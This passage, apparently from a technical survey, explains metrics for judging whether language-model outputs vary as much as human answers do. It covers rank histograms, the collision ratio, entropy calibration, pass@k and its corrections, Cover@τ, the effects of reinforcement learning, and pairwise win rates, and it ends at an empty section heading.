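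A pre-rank function tests only the property it measures. For colours, one such function counts how many of the other answers name the same colour. With nine outputs, the collapsed model then puts the reference in the lowest position 46% of the time, which reveals the collapse. But the uniform model's chart is flat, because the model gives every colour the same probability, so the number of matches has the same distribution whichever colour a person names. A function that gives blue a 1 and other colours a 0 reveals the uniform model's error, because the chart rises from 6% in the lowest position to 18% in the highest.

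For this reason, Allen and colleagues recommend using several simple functions that each test one property. In their simulations, separate functions for the average, the spread and the dependence between components each detected the fault they were designed for. The dependence function matters because, as *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) points out, every variable can have a flat chart while combinations of variables do not. In the two-digit example from the previous section, people write only 00 or 11 and a model picks each digit independently. Each digit's chart is flat, but people's digits always add up to 0 or 2, while the model's add up to 1 half of the time. With nine model outputs, a chart of the sums is U-shaped, with 19% in each outer position.

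### What a flat chart can hide

A model can ignore the prompt and still produce a flat rank histogram. Suppose casual readers spend between 0 and 30 minutes a day reading and keen readers between 30 and 60, with all times in each range equally common. Half of the prompts ask the model to answer as a casual reader and half as a keen one, but the model always picks a time between 0 and 60 minutes at random. Over all the prompts, the references also fall evenly between 0 and 60, so the histogram is flat.

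Separate charts for the two groups would reveal the fault. The casual readers' references rank lowest 20% of the time and almost never highest, and the keen readers' references do the opposite. *Rank histograms of stratified Monte-Carlo ensembles* studies this kind of split for forecasters who evaluate certain weather conditions separately. The evaluator must sort the prompts by something known before the reference is known, because sorting them by the reference itself would produce slopes even for a perfect model.

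A rank histogram can also look flat because errors cancel. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 forecasts by each of four forecasters, using a continuous version of the rank. All four histograms were essentially flat, although only one forecaster was ideal. Another ignored the current situation, and another mixed the correct forecast with a shifted copy. The last was wrong every time, because a third of its forecasts were too high, a third too low and a third too spread out. Its histogram was still flat because the forecasts that were too high or too low together produced a U, and those that were too spread out produced a dome that filled in the middle.

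A rank histogram is therefore unsuitable for ranking models. A proper score such as the CRPS distinguishes the ideal forecaster, whose expected score is 0.56, from the one who ignored the situation, whose expected score is 0.80.

An uneven rank histogram can also mislead. A model whose answers are too high on half of the prompts and too low on the other half produces a U-shaped histogram, even if its answers to each prompt vary by the right amount. An operator who mistook this for collapse and raised the temperature would make the model worse. Errors in the references can also produce a U, because careless survey answers make people seem more varied than they are.

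### The collision ratio

The collision ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by the target's. It requires neither an ordering of the answers nor a pre-rank function. Skobelev and colleagues estimate the target's collision probability from the share of pairs of different people who gave the same answer.

They also ask why a model trained on human answers would have the wrong amount of variation. Suppose one trains the same model many times, each time on a fresh sample of answers. Let b(k) be the average probability that the trained models give to answer k, minus the correct probability q(k). The average gap in collision probability is then:

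average C(p) − C(q) = variance + Σ b(k)² + 2 Σ q(k) b(k)

C is the collision probability, and the variance term is the variance of each answer's learned probability across training runs, summed over all answers. The first two terms are never negative, so they push towards collapse. For example, if 60% of people say yes and two training runs learn 70% and 50%, the average learned probability is right, but the average collision probability is 0.54 instead of 0.52. The last term is negative when the models give too little probability to common answers, and it can outweigh the other two. Training on a limited sample can therefore lead to too little spread or too much.

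Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap can't exceed the square root of the model's excess log loss (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For the uniform colour model, this limit is 0.45 and the actual gap is 0.13. For long texts, the limit is rarely useful because the excess loss adds up over the tokens. An excess of 0.01 per token over 500 tokens gives a limit of 2.2, but the gap can never exceed 1 anyway.

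Their first experiment used two artificial languages with known probabilities. For each language they trained 10,000 small models, 100 at each of 100 sample sizes. In one language, the models started from random weights and were over-dispersed at the smallest sample size but collapsed at most larger ones. In the other, the models started out strongly biased towards 32 common tokens, and their average ratio at the smallest sample size was about 4.5. In both languages, more data moved the ratio towards 1.

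The second experiment used the US General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Each prompt included a person's characteristics, such as age, sex, education and place, and a list of answers from which the model had to choose one. Skobelev and colleagues read each answer's probability directly from four small instruction-tuned models. The table gives the median ratio before any further training, taken over thousands of combinations of question and demographic group.

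| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

After fine-tuning on all the available survey answers, every median was between 0.99 and 1.02. But fine-tuning on less data could make the ratio worse. On the General Social Survey, the smaller Qwen model's ratio started near 1, rose as high as 2.22 with small training sets, and returned to near 1 with larger ones. The medians after full fine-tuning look slightly too good because the human figures included people whose answers the models had trained on. Compared only with people whose answers were not used in training or validation, those medians were between 1.03 and 1.08.

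The smaller Qwen model also shows that a ratio of 1 doesn't mean the answers are right. Skobelev and colleagues measured how much probability would have to move between answers for each model's distribution to match people's. Before fine-tuning, the median was at least 32% for every model on every survey, including this one. The smaller Qwen model therefore varied about as much as people did but often favoured different answers. The earlier colour model that prefers green is a more extreme case, because it puts half of its probability on the wrong colours. After full fine-tuning, the survey medians fell to between 6% and 11%, which is much better evidence of improvement than the ratios.

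A median can also hide faults that cancel out. If a model's answers are too uniform on half of the questions and too varied on the rest, its median ratio may still be close to 1.

In the third experiment, the same four models wrote Python programs for problems from CodeNet, a collection of programming-contest submissions. Identical programs are rare, so Skobelev and colleagues compared their syntax trees, which represent a program's structure without its variable names and formatting. The similarity of two programs is 1 minus the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other, divided by the total number of nodes in both. The ratio compares the average similarity of a model's programs with that of accepted human solutions. These are the medians for the problems that they could measure both before and after full fine-tuning:

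| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2B | 0.74 | 0.92 |

All four medians moved closer to 1, some from above and some from below. The Qwen models' low starting values are hard to interpret because the ratio covers only valid Python programs, which made up 43% of the smaller model's outputs and 14% of the larger one's before fine-tuning. The human programs had all passed the contest's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the models' extra variety may come from programs that are wrong in different ways.

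### Entropy calibration

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare a model's entropy with its log loss on human text. A model is *entropy calibrated* if the two are equal:

−Σ p(y) ln p(y) = −Σ q(y) ln p(y)

The left side is the average surprise (negative log probability) that the model assigns to its own outputs, and the right side is the average it assigns to people's. If the left side is larger, the model's outputs vary more than the accuracy of its predictions warrants. If it is smaller, the model is overconfident. The earlier comparison of perplexities on human text and on a model's own samples is the same check on a different scale.

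This check and the collision ratio catch different faults:

| Model | Collision ratio | Entropy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Collapsed | 2.17 | 0 | ∞ |
| Uniform | 0.72 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Green 60%, blue 30%, red 10% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.46 |
| Blue 62%, red 23%, green 15% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The uniform model passes the entropy check but not the collision check, and the model weighted toward green does the opposite. The last model passes both even though its proportions are slightly wrong.

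Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to coding problems for up to 1,024 tokens. On human text, the log loss per token stayed constant or fell slightly as the text went on. In the models' own text, the entropy per token kept rising, so the models were over-dispersed, and increasingly so with length. This is probably because a model occasionally picks an odd token, which stays in its context and makes further odd tokens more likely. Short samples would hardly show this effect, which may be why the earlier comparison on dialogue found base models close to calibrated.

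Calibration error on articles and stories fell only slowly as models grew. At the rate typical of these results, reducing it tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data. The error fell faster on code. Cao and colleagues suggest that this is because rare tokens make up less of code than of prose, so models have fewer chances to go off course.

Instruction tuning lowered the entropy, leaving the largest tuned models with too little. Lowering the temperature also reduced the entropy. Both changes increased the log loss on human text, so a model can move closer to entropy calibration while its forecasts get worse. Evaluators should therefore check the log loss as well as the gap between it and the entropy. Cao and colleagues prove that in theory one can close the gap without raising the log loss, by making each token less likely if it tends to lead to unpredictable text. Their procedure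 is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every step.

### Comparing outputs with the training data

A model's outputs may vary less than people's because its training data did, or because it failed to learn the variation in that data. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, tested the second possibility with OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three families of open models with public training data. They took 20,000 openings of three to five tokens from the training text and compared the original continuations with those the models generated.

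Most openings have only one original continuation, so nobody can measure the variation for each opening separately. Wu and Farnia instead compare continuations of similar openings. The simpler of their two measures is:

effective number = Σ k(x, x′)² / Σ k(x, x′)² k(y, y′)²

The sums run over all pairs of examples. k(x, x′) is the similarity of two openings and k(y, y′) is the similarity of their continuations, both calculated from embeddings. The measure is 1 divided by the average squared similarity of the continuations, with more weight on pairs whose openings are alike. If everyone answers the same colour prompt and only exact matches count as similar, the measure is roughly 1 divided by the collision probability, which is 2.2 for people's answers.

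| Model family | Training text | Plain sampling | Nucleus sampling | Most likely token each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 67.4 | 56.8 | 55.1 | 46.2 |
| Pythia | 53.4 | 49.0 | 47.5 | 41.0 |
| GPT-Neo | 53.0 | 49.6 | 48.5 | 43.3 |

The models' continuations were less varied than the training text under every sampling method. The other measure, conditional von Neumann entropy, gave the same order. By that measure, the gap also persisted for continuations of up to 64 tokens, though it shrank with longer openings. These results did not involve preference training, which narrows outputs further.

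The last column is a reason to read these numbers cautiously. A model that always picks the most likely token gives the same continuation to an opening every time, so its true effective number is 1. The measure still gives it 41 to 46, because even similar openings lead to different continuations. Most of each number therefore reflects differences between openings, and the measure can't show how much a model's output varies when it gets the same prompt again. Drawing several outputs for each prompt would measure this variation directly.

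The results also seem to conflict with those of Cao and colleagues, who found too much variation in base models, including Pythia. But Cao and colleagues measure how unpredictable each token is over long texts, while Wu and Farnia measure how similar mostly short texts are in an embedding. Texts that drift into odd wording have high token entropy, but an embedding may still place many of them close together. Neither group tested this explanation.

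Raising the temperature would increase the effective number, but Wu and Farnia found that matching the training text's conditional entropy in this way was not enough. A higher temperature makes all unlikely tokens more likely, including ones people would never write.

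## Pass@k

The scores and checks so far compare a model's answers with people's. Someone who wants a working program or a correct proof has a simpler concern, which is whether at least one of several attempts succeeds. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k independent outputs is correct. If each output is correct with probability v, all k fail with probability (1 − v)^k, so for a single prompt:

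pass@k = 1 − (1 − v)^k

A model that solves a problem in 20% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 0.20 and a pass@10 of 0.89. The pass@k for a whole benchmark is the average over its problems.

Whether pass@k rewards variety depends on which answers the checker accepts. It is not a measure of variety, though it is easy to mistake for one because it uses several outputs.

### Origin in code generation

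Two programs can do the same job while sharing almost no lines, so comparing a model's program with a reference program is a poor test. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) evaluated programs by running them. Its system translated pseudocode, a line-by-line description in plain English, into C++. The system tried combinations of candidate lines until one passed the public tests, and the final program also had to pass hidden tests. The paper reported the "success rate at B", the share of cases solved within B trials. With 100 trials, the best method solved 44.7%, compared with about a quarter for the single most likely translation. The trials were not independent because they were steps in a search.

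In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to independent samples. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, on 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

### Estimating pass@k

The obvious method is to draw k outputs and see whether any of them passes, but this gives only a 0 or a 1 for each problem and is therefore noisy. Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n, count the c correct outputs, and calculate:

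estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct output. Any k of the n independent outputs are also independent, so the estimate is unbiased. For example, if 3 of 10 outputs pass, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 24/45, or 0.53.

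Putting the observed success rate into the first formula gives 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, but estimates made this way are too low on average. As with the plug-in Brier score, the error comes from pairing each output with itself.

Since pass@k is a polynomial of degree k in the model's probabilities, an unbiased estimate needs at least k outputs, and more are better. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) warns that rankings become unstable when k is close to the number of outputs, and *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) finds that two to four times k outputs are enough for a stable estimate.

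The evaluator must also calculate pass@k for each problem before averaging, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out. Suppose a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@10 is 0.5, but calculating it from the overall success rate of 50% gives 0.999. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises the cruder mistake of counting the test cases that one program passes as if they were separate attempts.

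### When any valid answer counts

If the checker accepts every real colour as an answer to "Name a colour", the honest, collapsed and uniform models all score 1 for every k. Only v, the total probability of valid answers, affects the score, so k copies of "blue" also score 1. *LUMOS* (2026) likewise notes that pass@k in mathematics does not measure how varied the correct solutions are.

The collapsed model can even score higher than a more varied one. Suppose another model spreads its answers over fifty colours in the same proportions as people do, but replies with something other than a colour 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 0.95, while the collapsed model's is 1. The difference is negligible by k = 10, but the varied model never scores higher.

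On hard problems, a model may not know which approach will work, and trying several improves its chances. Chen and colleagues found that for one of their smaller models the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Comparing two models at a single temperature can therefore favour one at small k and the other at large k, simply because of the temperature chosen.

### When one hidden answer counts

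Now suppose that the evaluator draws one person's colour, hides it from the model, and gives a point if any of k outputs matches it. The expected score is:

pass@k = Σ q(a) · [1 − (1 − p(a))^k]

With k = 1 this is the single-reference match, which always answering "blue" maximises. With larger k the ranking changes:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.460 | 0.676 | 0.847 | 0.957 |
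| Collapsed | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Uniform | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.802 | 0.983 |
| Best possible | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.858 | 0.987 |

Each of the three models ranks first for some k, so an evaluator could produce almost any ranking by choosing k. The honest model ranks first of the three at k = 2 and k = 4, but a different distribution would score higher even at those values.

Slightly increasing p(a), the model's probability of answer a, helps only if the person chose a and the other k − 1 outputs all missed it, so the score rises at the rate k · q(a) · (1 − p(a))^(k−1). In the best distribution, this rate is the same for every answer the model uses, and no unused answer has a higher rate. Otherwise, moving some probability to the answer with the higher rate would raise the score.

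For k = 2, the best model answers blue two-thirds of the time, red one-third of the time and green never. At these probabilities, giving more probability to blue raises the score at a rate of 2 × 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.4, and giving more to red raises it at the same rate, 2 × 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.4. The rate for green is only 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so moving probability to green would lower the score. This model scores 0.700, compared with 0.676 for the honest one.

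As k grows, more of the outputs repeat "blue" and add nothing, so the best distribution becomes flatter. For k = 4 it is about 51% blue, 38% red and 11% green, and for k = 10 it is about 39%, 35% and 26%. From k = 6 onwards, even the uniform model scores higher than the honest one. Pass@k with a hidden answer therefore penalises collapse, but the spread it rewards changes with k instead of matching how often people give each answer.

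These optima assume independent outputs. A sampler that always produces each of the three colours once in three outputs has a pass@3 of 1, whereas the best independent sampler reaches 0.80.

### Splitting pass@1 into two parts

Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, shows exactly how pass@1 differs from a proper score:

pass@1 = ½ · Brier score + ½ · collision probability

This follows from the definition of the Brier score, which is twice the probability of the reference answer minus the collision probability. The collapsed model's pass@1 of 0.60 is the average of its Brier score of 0.20 and its collision probability of 1. For the honest model, the Brier score and collision probability are both 0.23, so pass@1 is also 0.23.

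The second part, which Fan calls the *sharpening term*, doesn't depend on the reference. It increases whenever a model repeats itself more, whether the repeated answer is right or wrong. Subtracting it leaves half the Brier score, which is strictly proper.

Fan proves that subtracting half the collision probability is the only correction to pass@1 that doesn't depend on the reference and gives a strictly proper score, apart from added constants. If an evaluator subtracts only a quarter of the collision probability, the highest-scoring colour model answers blue 80% of the time and red 20%. If the evaluator subtracts all of it, the highest-scoring model is too flat, with 47% blue, 32% red and 22% green.

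### Correcting pass@k

Fan extends the split to any score that depends only on the probability of the correct answer, including pass@k. The correction to subtract is:

Σ ∫₀^p(a) k s (1 − s)^(k−1) ds

The sum runs over all answers a. To see why this works, consider how the expected corrected score changes when p(a) increases a little. The uncorrected score rises at the rate k · q(a) · (1 − p(a))^(k−1), and the correction takes away k · p(a) · (1 − p(a))^(k−1). The difference is:

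k · (1 − p(a))^(k−1) · (q(a) − p(a))

This is positive when p(a) is below q(a) and negative when p(a) is above q(a). Each answer's contribution is therefore highest when its probability matches the target, so the best distribution is p = q.

For k = 1 the correction is half the collision probability, as before. For k = 2 it is the sum of p² − ⅔p³, which is 0.297 for the honest model and 0.333 for the model that is best at pass@2. The honest model now wins:

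| Model | Pass@2 | Corrected pass@2 | Pass@10 | Corrected pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.676 | 0.379 | 0.957 | 0.758 |
| Best at pass@2 | 0.700 | 0.367 | 0.895 | 0.720 |
| Best at pass@10 | 0.596 | 0.334 | 0.987 | 0.739 |
| Uniform | 0.556 | 0.296 | 0.983 | 0.730 |
| Collapsed | 0.600 | 0.267 | 0.600 | 0.509 |

The correction also explains why the best distributions for pass@2 and pass@10 err in opposite directions. It removes a reward of k · p · (1 − p)^(k−1), which rises with an answer's probability p up to 1/k and then falls. Uncorrected pass@k therefore favours the more common answers among those less likely than 1/k, and the rarer answers among those more likely than 1/k. With k = 2 the turning point is 50%, so the score shifts probability from green to red. With k = 10 it is 10%, so the score moves all three colours towards equal shares.

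An evaluator can estimate the corrected score without bias from k + 1 outputs per prompt, since the score is a polynomial of degree k + 1. The extra outputs make the score more sensitive to missing answers. The model that is best at pass@2 never outputs green, and the penalty for this is 0.038 on the corrected pass@10 but only 0.008 on half the Brier score. For long texts, however, the corrected score is as hard to use as the Brier score, because outputs almost never match exactly.

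### Reinforcement learning and pass@k

Fan argues that a spread of answers is useful even for a mathematics problem with one correct answer, because a model often can't tell similar problems apart. Suppose that 70% of the problems in a group have answer A, while the other 30% contain a subtle extra condition and have answer B. If the model can't distinguish the two kinds, it has to use the same output distribution for both. Always answering A gives the highest pass@1, but then no number of attempts will solve the other 30%. A model that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time can solve those problems with repeated attempts, and a majority vote over many of its outputs still returns A.

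Training on pass@1 should therefore lead a model to stop giving the less common correct answers. Most reinforcement learning for mathematics and code trains on pass@1 or something close to it, since it rewards each output for being correct. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Fan trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, for 150 steps with GRPO, then tested it on 16 outputs for each of the 500 math problems in MATH-500.

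| Measure on MATH-500 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, temperature 1.0 | 0.388 | 0.514 |
| Pass@1, temperature 0.6 | 0.515 | 0.557 |
| Majority vote of 16, temperature 0.6 | 0.680 | 0.668 |
| Pass@16, temperature 0.6 | 0.836 | 0.836 |

Training gives a large gain in pass@1 at temperature 1.0, as does lowering the original model's temperature to 0.6 without any training. After training, majority-vote accuracy was slightly lower and pass@16 was unchanged. On a harder set of competition problems, pass@16 fell from 0.567 to 0.537. These results are consistent with training mainly making the model repeat answers it already favoured, but they come from one fairly short run on one small model.

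Larger experiments found much the same. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) provided the first broad evidence in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which tested models on mathematics, code and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better at small k, but the original models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a smaller reversal for a 14-billion-parameter model, whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633.

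Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls this reversal *pass@k inversion* and looks for the problems responsible. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO three times and drew 256 outputs per problem. These are the average results, in percent, on olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.2 | 39.2 | 57.8 | 69.1 |
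| After GRPO | 25.1 | 49.6 | 60.8 | 68.3 |

The overall inversion at k = 256 is only 0.8 points, about the size of the variation between training runs, and there was no inversion on the easier MATH-500. But pass@256 fell by 39 points on what Zhou calls boundary problems, which the original model solved in fewer than 10% of its attempts but had a better than 40% chance of solving within 256 attempts. The exact size of this loss needs confirmation, because Zhou also lists 654 boundary problems lost on average but only 201 lost among all problems, and the two figures can't both be right if they cover the same problems.

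Zhou's explanation is that rare correct solutions seldom come up during training. If the model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no correct solution 92% of the time. All eight outputs then get the same reward, so the problem contributes almost nothing to that training step. Meanwhile, training on easier problems makes the same network more confident in general, and the model may stop producing the rare solution before training reinforces it.

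To test this, Zhou drew eight outputs for each problem from the original model. If none was correct, training kept the new model close to the original on that problem instead of applying GRPO. This raised pass@1 to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%, so keeping the rare solutions didn't lower single-attempt accuracy.

Other changes to training also help. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, pooled a model's solutions to each problem with its solutions to three rephrased versions, which raised average pass@32 by 4 to 5 points for two Qwen3 models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) often improved pass@k at both small and large k by training on problems near the limit of what the model could solve. Loss of coverage therefore seems common with standard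 methods but avoidable in reinforcement learning.

Fan proposes removing the sharpening term from the reward for most of training. An output then earns 1 if it is correct, minus the share of the group's other outputs that give the same answer. So far only simulations support this. In one simulation, where the model was slow to learn what distinguishes similar problems, the corrected reward raised pass@16 from GRPO's 0.866 to 0.978 but lowered pass@1 from 0.769 to 0.723. Restoring the sharpening term near the end of training recovered most of the lost pass@1.

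### Lucky guesses and Cover@τ

A high pass@k at large k doesn't prove that a model can solve the problems, because any answer with a probability above zero will eventually appear. A program that picks at random from 30 possible answers has a pass@1 of 0.03, but a pass@64 of 0.89 and a pass@256 above 0.999. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Beyond Pass@k*, found such a case in a test set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. With 8,192 attempts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved every problem without further training.

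*Cover@τ* is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. Suppose model A solves each problem in half of its attempts, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. Pass@10 is 0.999 for A and 0.5 for B, but Cover@0.8 is 0 for A and 0.5 for B.

Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. For a problem with success probability v:

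1 − (1 − v)^k = ∫₀^v k (1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ

The integral adds up the weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) over every threshold that the problem meets. Averaging over problems turns "does this problem meet the threshold?" into the share of problems that do, which gives:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k (1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

The weights add up to 1. For k = 1 they are equal, so pass@1 is the plain average of Cover@τ. For k = 10, 89% of the weight is on thresholds below 0.2, and for k = 256, 92% is on thresholds below 0.01. Pass@k is therefore almost uninformative about reliability when k is large.

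Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several reinforcement learning methods and tested the resulting models on five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems. The original model solved 14.9% of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts (Cover@0.2), but only 1.1% in at least four-fifths (Cover@0.8). GRPO raised these shares to 22.7% and 12.0%. KL-Cov, a variant that limits the updates most likely to reduce variety, raised them to 33.6% and 23.3%. On a separate integration task, GRPO scored highest on pass@1 and Cover@0.2, while KL-Cov scored highest on Cover@0.8. The original model can therefore do better at very large k and still do much worse at any useful level of reliability.

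But guessing doesn't explain every inversion. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in GSM8K, a school-level math benchmark. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found the inversion in code, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

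Cover@τ measures reliability better than pass@k does, but it doesn't reward calibrated diversity either. If the reference is one person's hidden colour, the honest model's Cover@0.5 is 0.6, because it gives only blue a probability of at least 50%. A model that answers blue half of the time and red the other half gets 0.9. At τ = 0.2, the uniform model gets a perfect score and the honest model gets 0.9.

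### Where a cheap checker exists

None of this matters much to a user who needs one working answer and can test each attempt automatically. Pass@k measures that user's outcome directly, and k should be the number of attempts the user can make. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), one open model solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, with a single attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Pass@k suits formal proofs even better, since a proof checker verifies every step.

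A sampler that coordinates its k outputs is also legitimate here if users will get the whole set. The evaluator should then test whole sets of k outputs, because the estimator that picks k outputs from a larger sample assumes that the outputs are independent.

Without a checker, the user has to find any correct output in the set. A fine-tuned version of Codex produced at least one correct program in 100 attempts for 77.5% of Chen and colleagues' problems. When they selected the one program with the highest average log probability per token, it was correct for only 44.5%. *Large Language Monkeys* likewise found that majority voting and learned quality ratings stopped improving after several hundred samples, even where more sampling kept producing new correct answers.

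Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers also limits how much repeated sampling can help. Suppose 10% of a model's programs are correct, 5% are wrong but pass the tests, and the rest fail. A user who keeps sampling until a program passes will get a correct one only two-thirds of the time, no matter how many attempts are allowed. Pass@k measured with the same tests would still approach 1 as k grows. On two coding benchmarks, Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produced more of these false passes, and that when wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

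Developers who train directly on pass@k should also track pass@1, because it can fall. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*. For any single problem, changes that raise pass@k also raise pass@1. But training on pass@k multiplies each problem's influence by k(1 − v)^(k−1), where v is the model's success rate on that problem. With k = 10, a problem the model solves 10% of the time counts about 200 times as much as one it solves half the time. If learning the hard problems makes the model worse at the easier ones, average pass@1 drops. A higher pass@k doesn't make up for that drop for anyone who has no dependable checker or can't wait for ten attempts.

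## Pairwise win rates

Pass@k needs a checker that can distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones. No such checker exists for a joke, a letter of condolence or a short story, and comparing the output with a reference answer helps little because a good story need not resemble the reference. Evaluators therefore show a judge one output from each of two models and ask which is better. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) describes a general shift from references to such preferences, driven by open-ended, subjective tasks. A model's *win rate* is the share of comparisons its output wins, with a tie usually counted as half a win.

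### From votes to a rating

The judge can be a person or another language model. On Arena, a public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and votes. The simplest way to rank the models is to average each one's win rates, but this ignores the strength of its opponents and requires every model to meet every other (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*).

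Most leaderboards instead fit the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each model a rating ξ and assumes:

P(A beats B) = exp(ξ_A) / (exp(ξ_A) + exp(ξ_B))

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between two models' ratings. The leaderboard uses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, then rescales them. On the chess rating scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a model that wins 57% of its comparisons with another is 49 points ahead. The formula can also rank models that have never been compared directly, because it assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A would beat C.

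### One answer per prompt is enough

Suppose a model with output distribution p faces a fixed opponent. Let v(a) be the chance that answer a beats the opponent's output, averaged over the opponent's outputs and the judges. The model's expected win rate is:

win rate = Σ p(a) · v(a)

This is linear in p, so, as with every score that uses one output per prompt, a model does best by always giving the same answer, here the one with the highest v(a). If several answers tie, any mixture of them does equally well.

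In the colour example, let the judges come from the same population as the answers. Each judge has a colour in mind, prefers the output that names it, and picks at random if both outputs name it or neither does. The win rate then works out as one half plus half the difference between the two models' match rates:

| Model | Matches the judge's colour | Wins against the honest model |
|---|---|---|
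| Honest | 46% | 50% |
| Collapsed | 60% | 57% |
| Uniform | 33% | 44% |

A blue answer beats the honest model's output 57% of the time, compared with 42% for a red answer and 32% for a green one, so the honest model lowers its own win rate whenever it answers red or green. The collapsed model wins even though the judges vote sincerely and represent the population perfectly.

The same single answer is still the best when win rates are converted into ratings. When a new model joins a leaderboard whose other ratings have settled, its rating is the number at which the formula predicts the number of wins it actually had, so more wins mean a higher rating.

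Varying its answers can help a model against an opponent that adapts, if the majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose 40% of judges rank the colours blue, red, green, 35% rank them red, green, blue, and 25% rank them green, blue, red. Most judges then prefer blue to red, red to green and green to blue, so every fixed answer loses to some other. A model that answers blue 50% of the time, red 20% and green 30% wins half of its comparisons against any opponent. These proportions depend on the sizes of the three majorities, and they differ from the shares of judges who like each colour best, which are 40%, 35% and 25%.

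### Pooling judges with different tastes

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when judges disagree, a Bradley–Terry fit to comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average chance that a judge prefers an answer to the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for each rival a voter ranks lower.

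The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of judges rank tragedies first, comedies second and horror stories third, while 40% rank comedies first, horror stories second and tragedies third. Comedies win the Borda count, even though most judges prefer tragedies.

| Story | Against tragedy | Against comedy | Against horror | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tragedy | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
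| Comedy | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Horror | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Comedy ranks first because nobody ranks it last, although most judges would choose a tragedy over either alternative. A model that maximises this rating writes a comedy every time, so its output no longer reflects the 60–40 split in people's tastes. If the evaluator drops horror from the comparison, tragedy beats comedy by 60% to 40%. The order of the two stories therefore depends on whether the comparison includes a third that nobody likes best.

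Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary assistant for college applicants. Most of its customers come from richer families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes teaches the assistant to mention the grant less often, although the poorer minority depends on it. The researchers propose learning a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that a wide range reveals disagreement.

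### A preference for typical text

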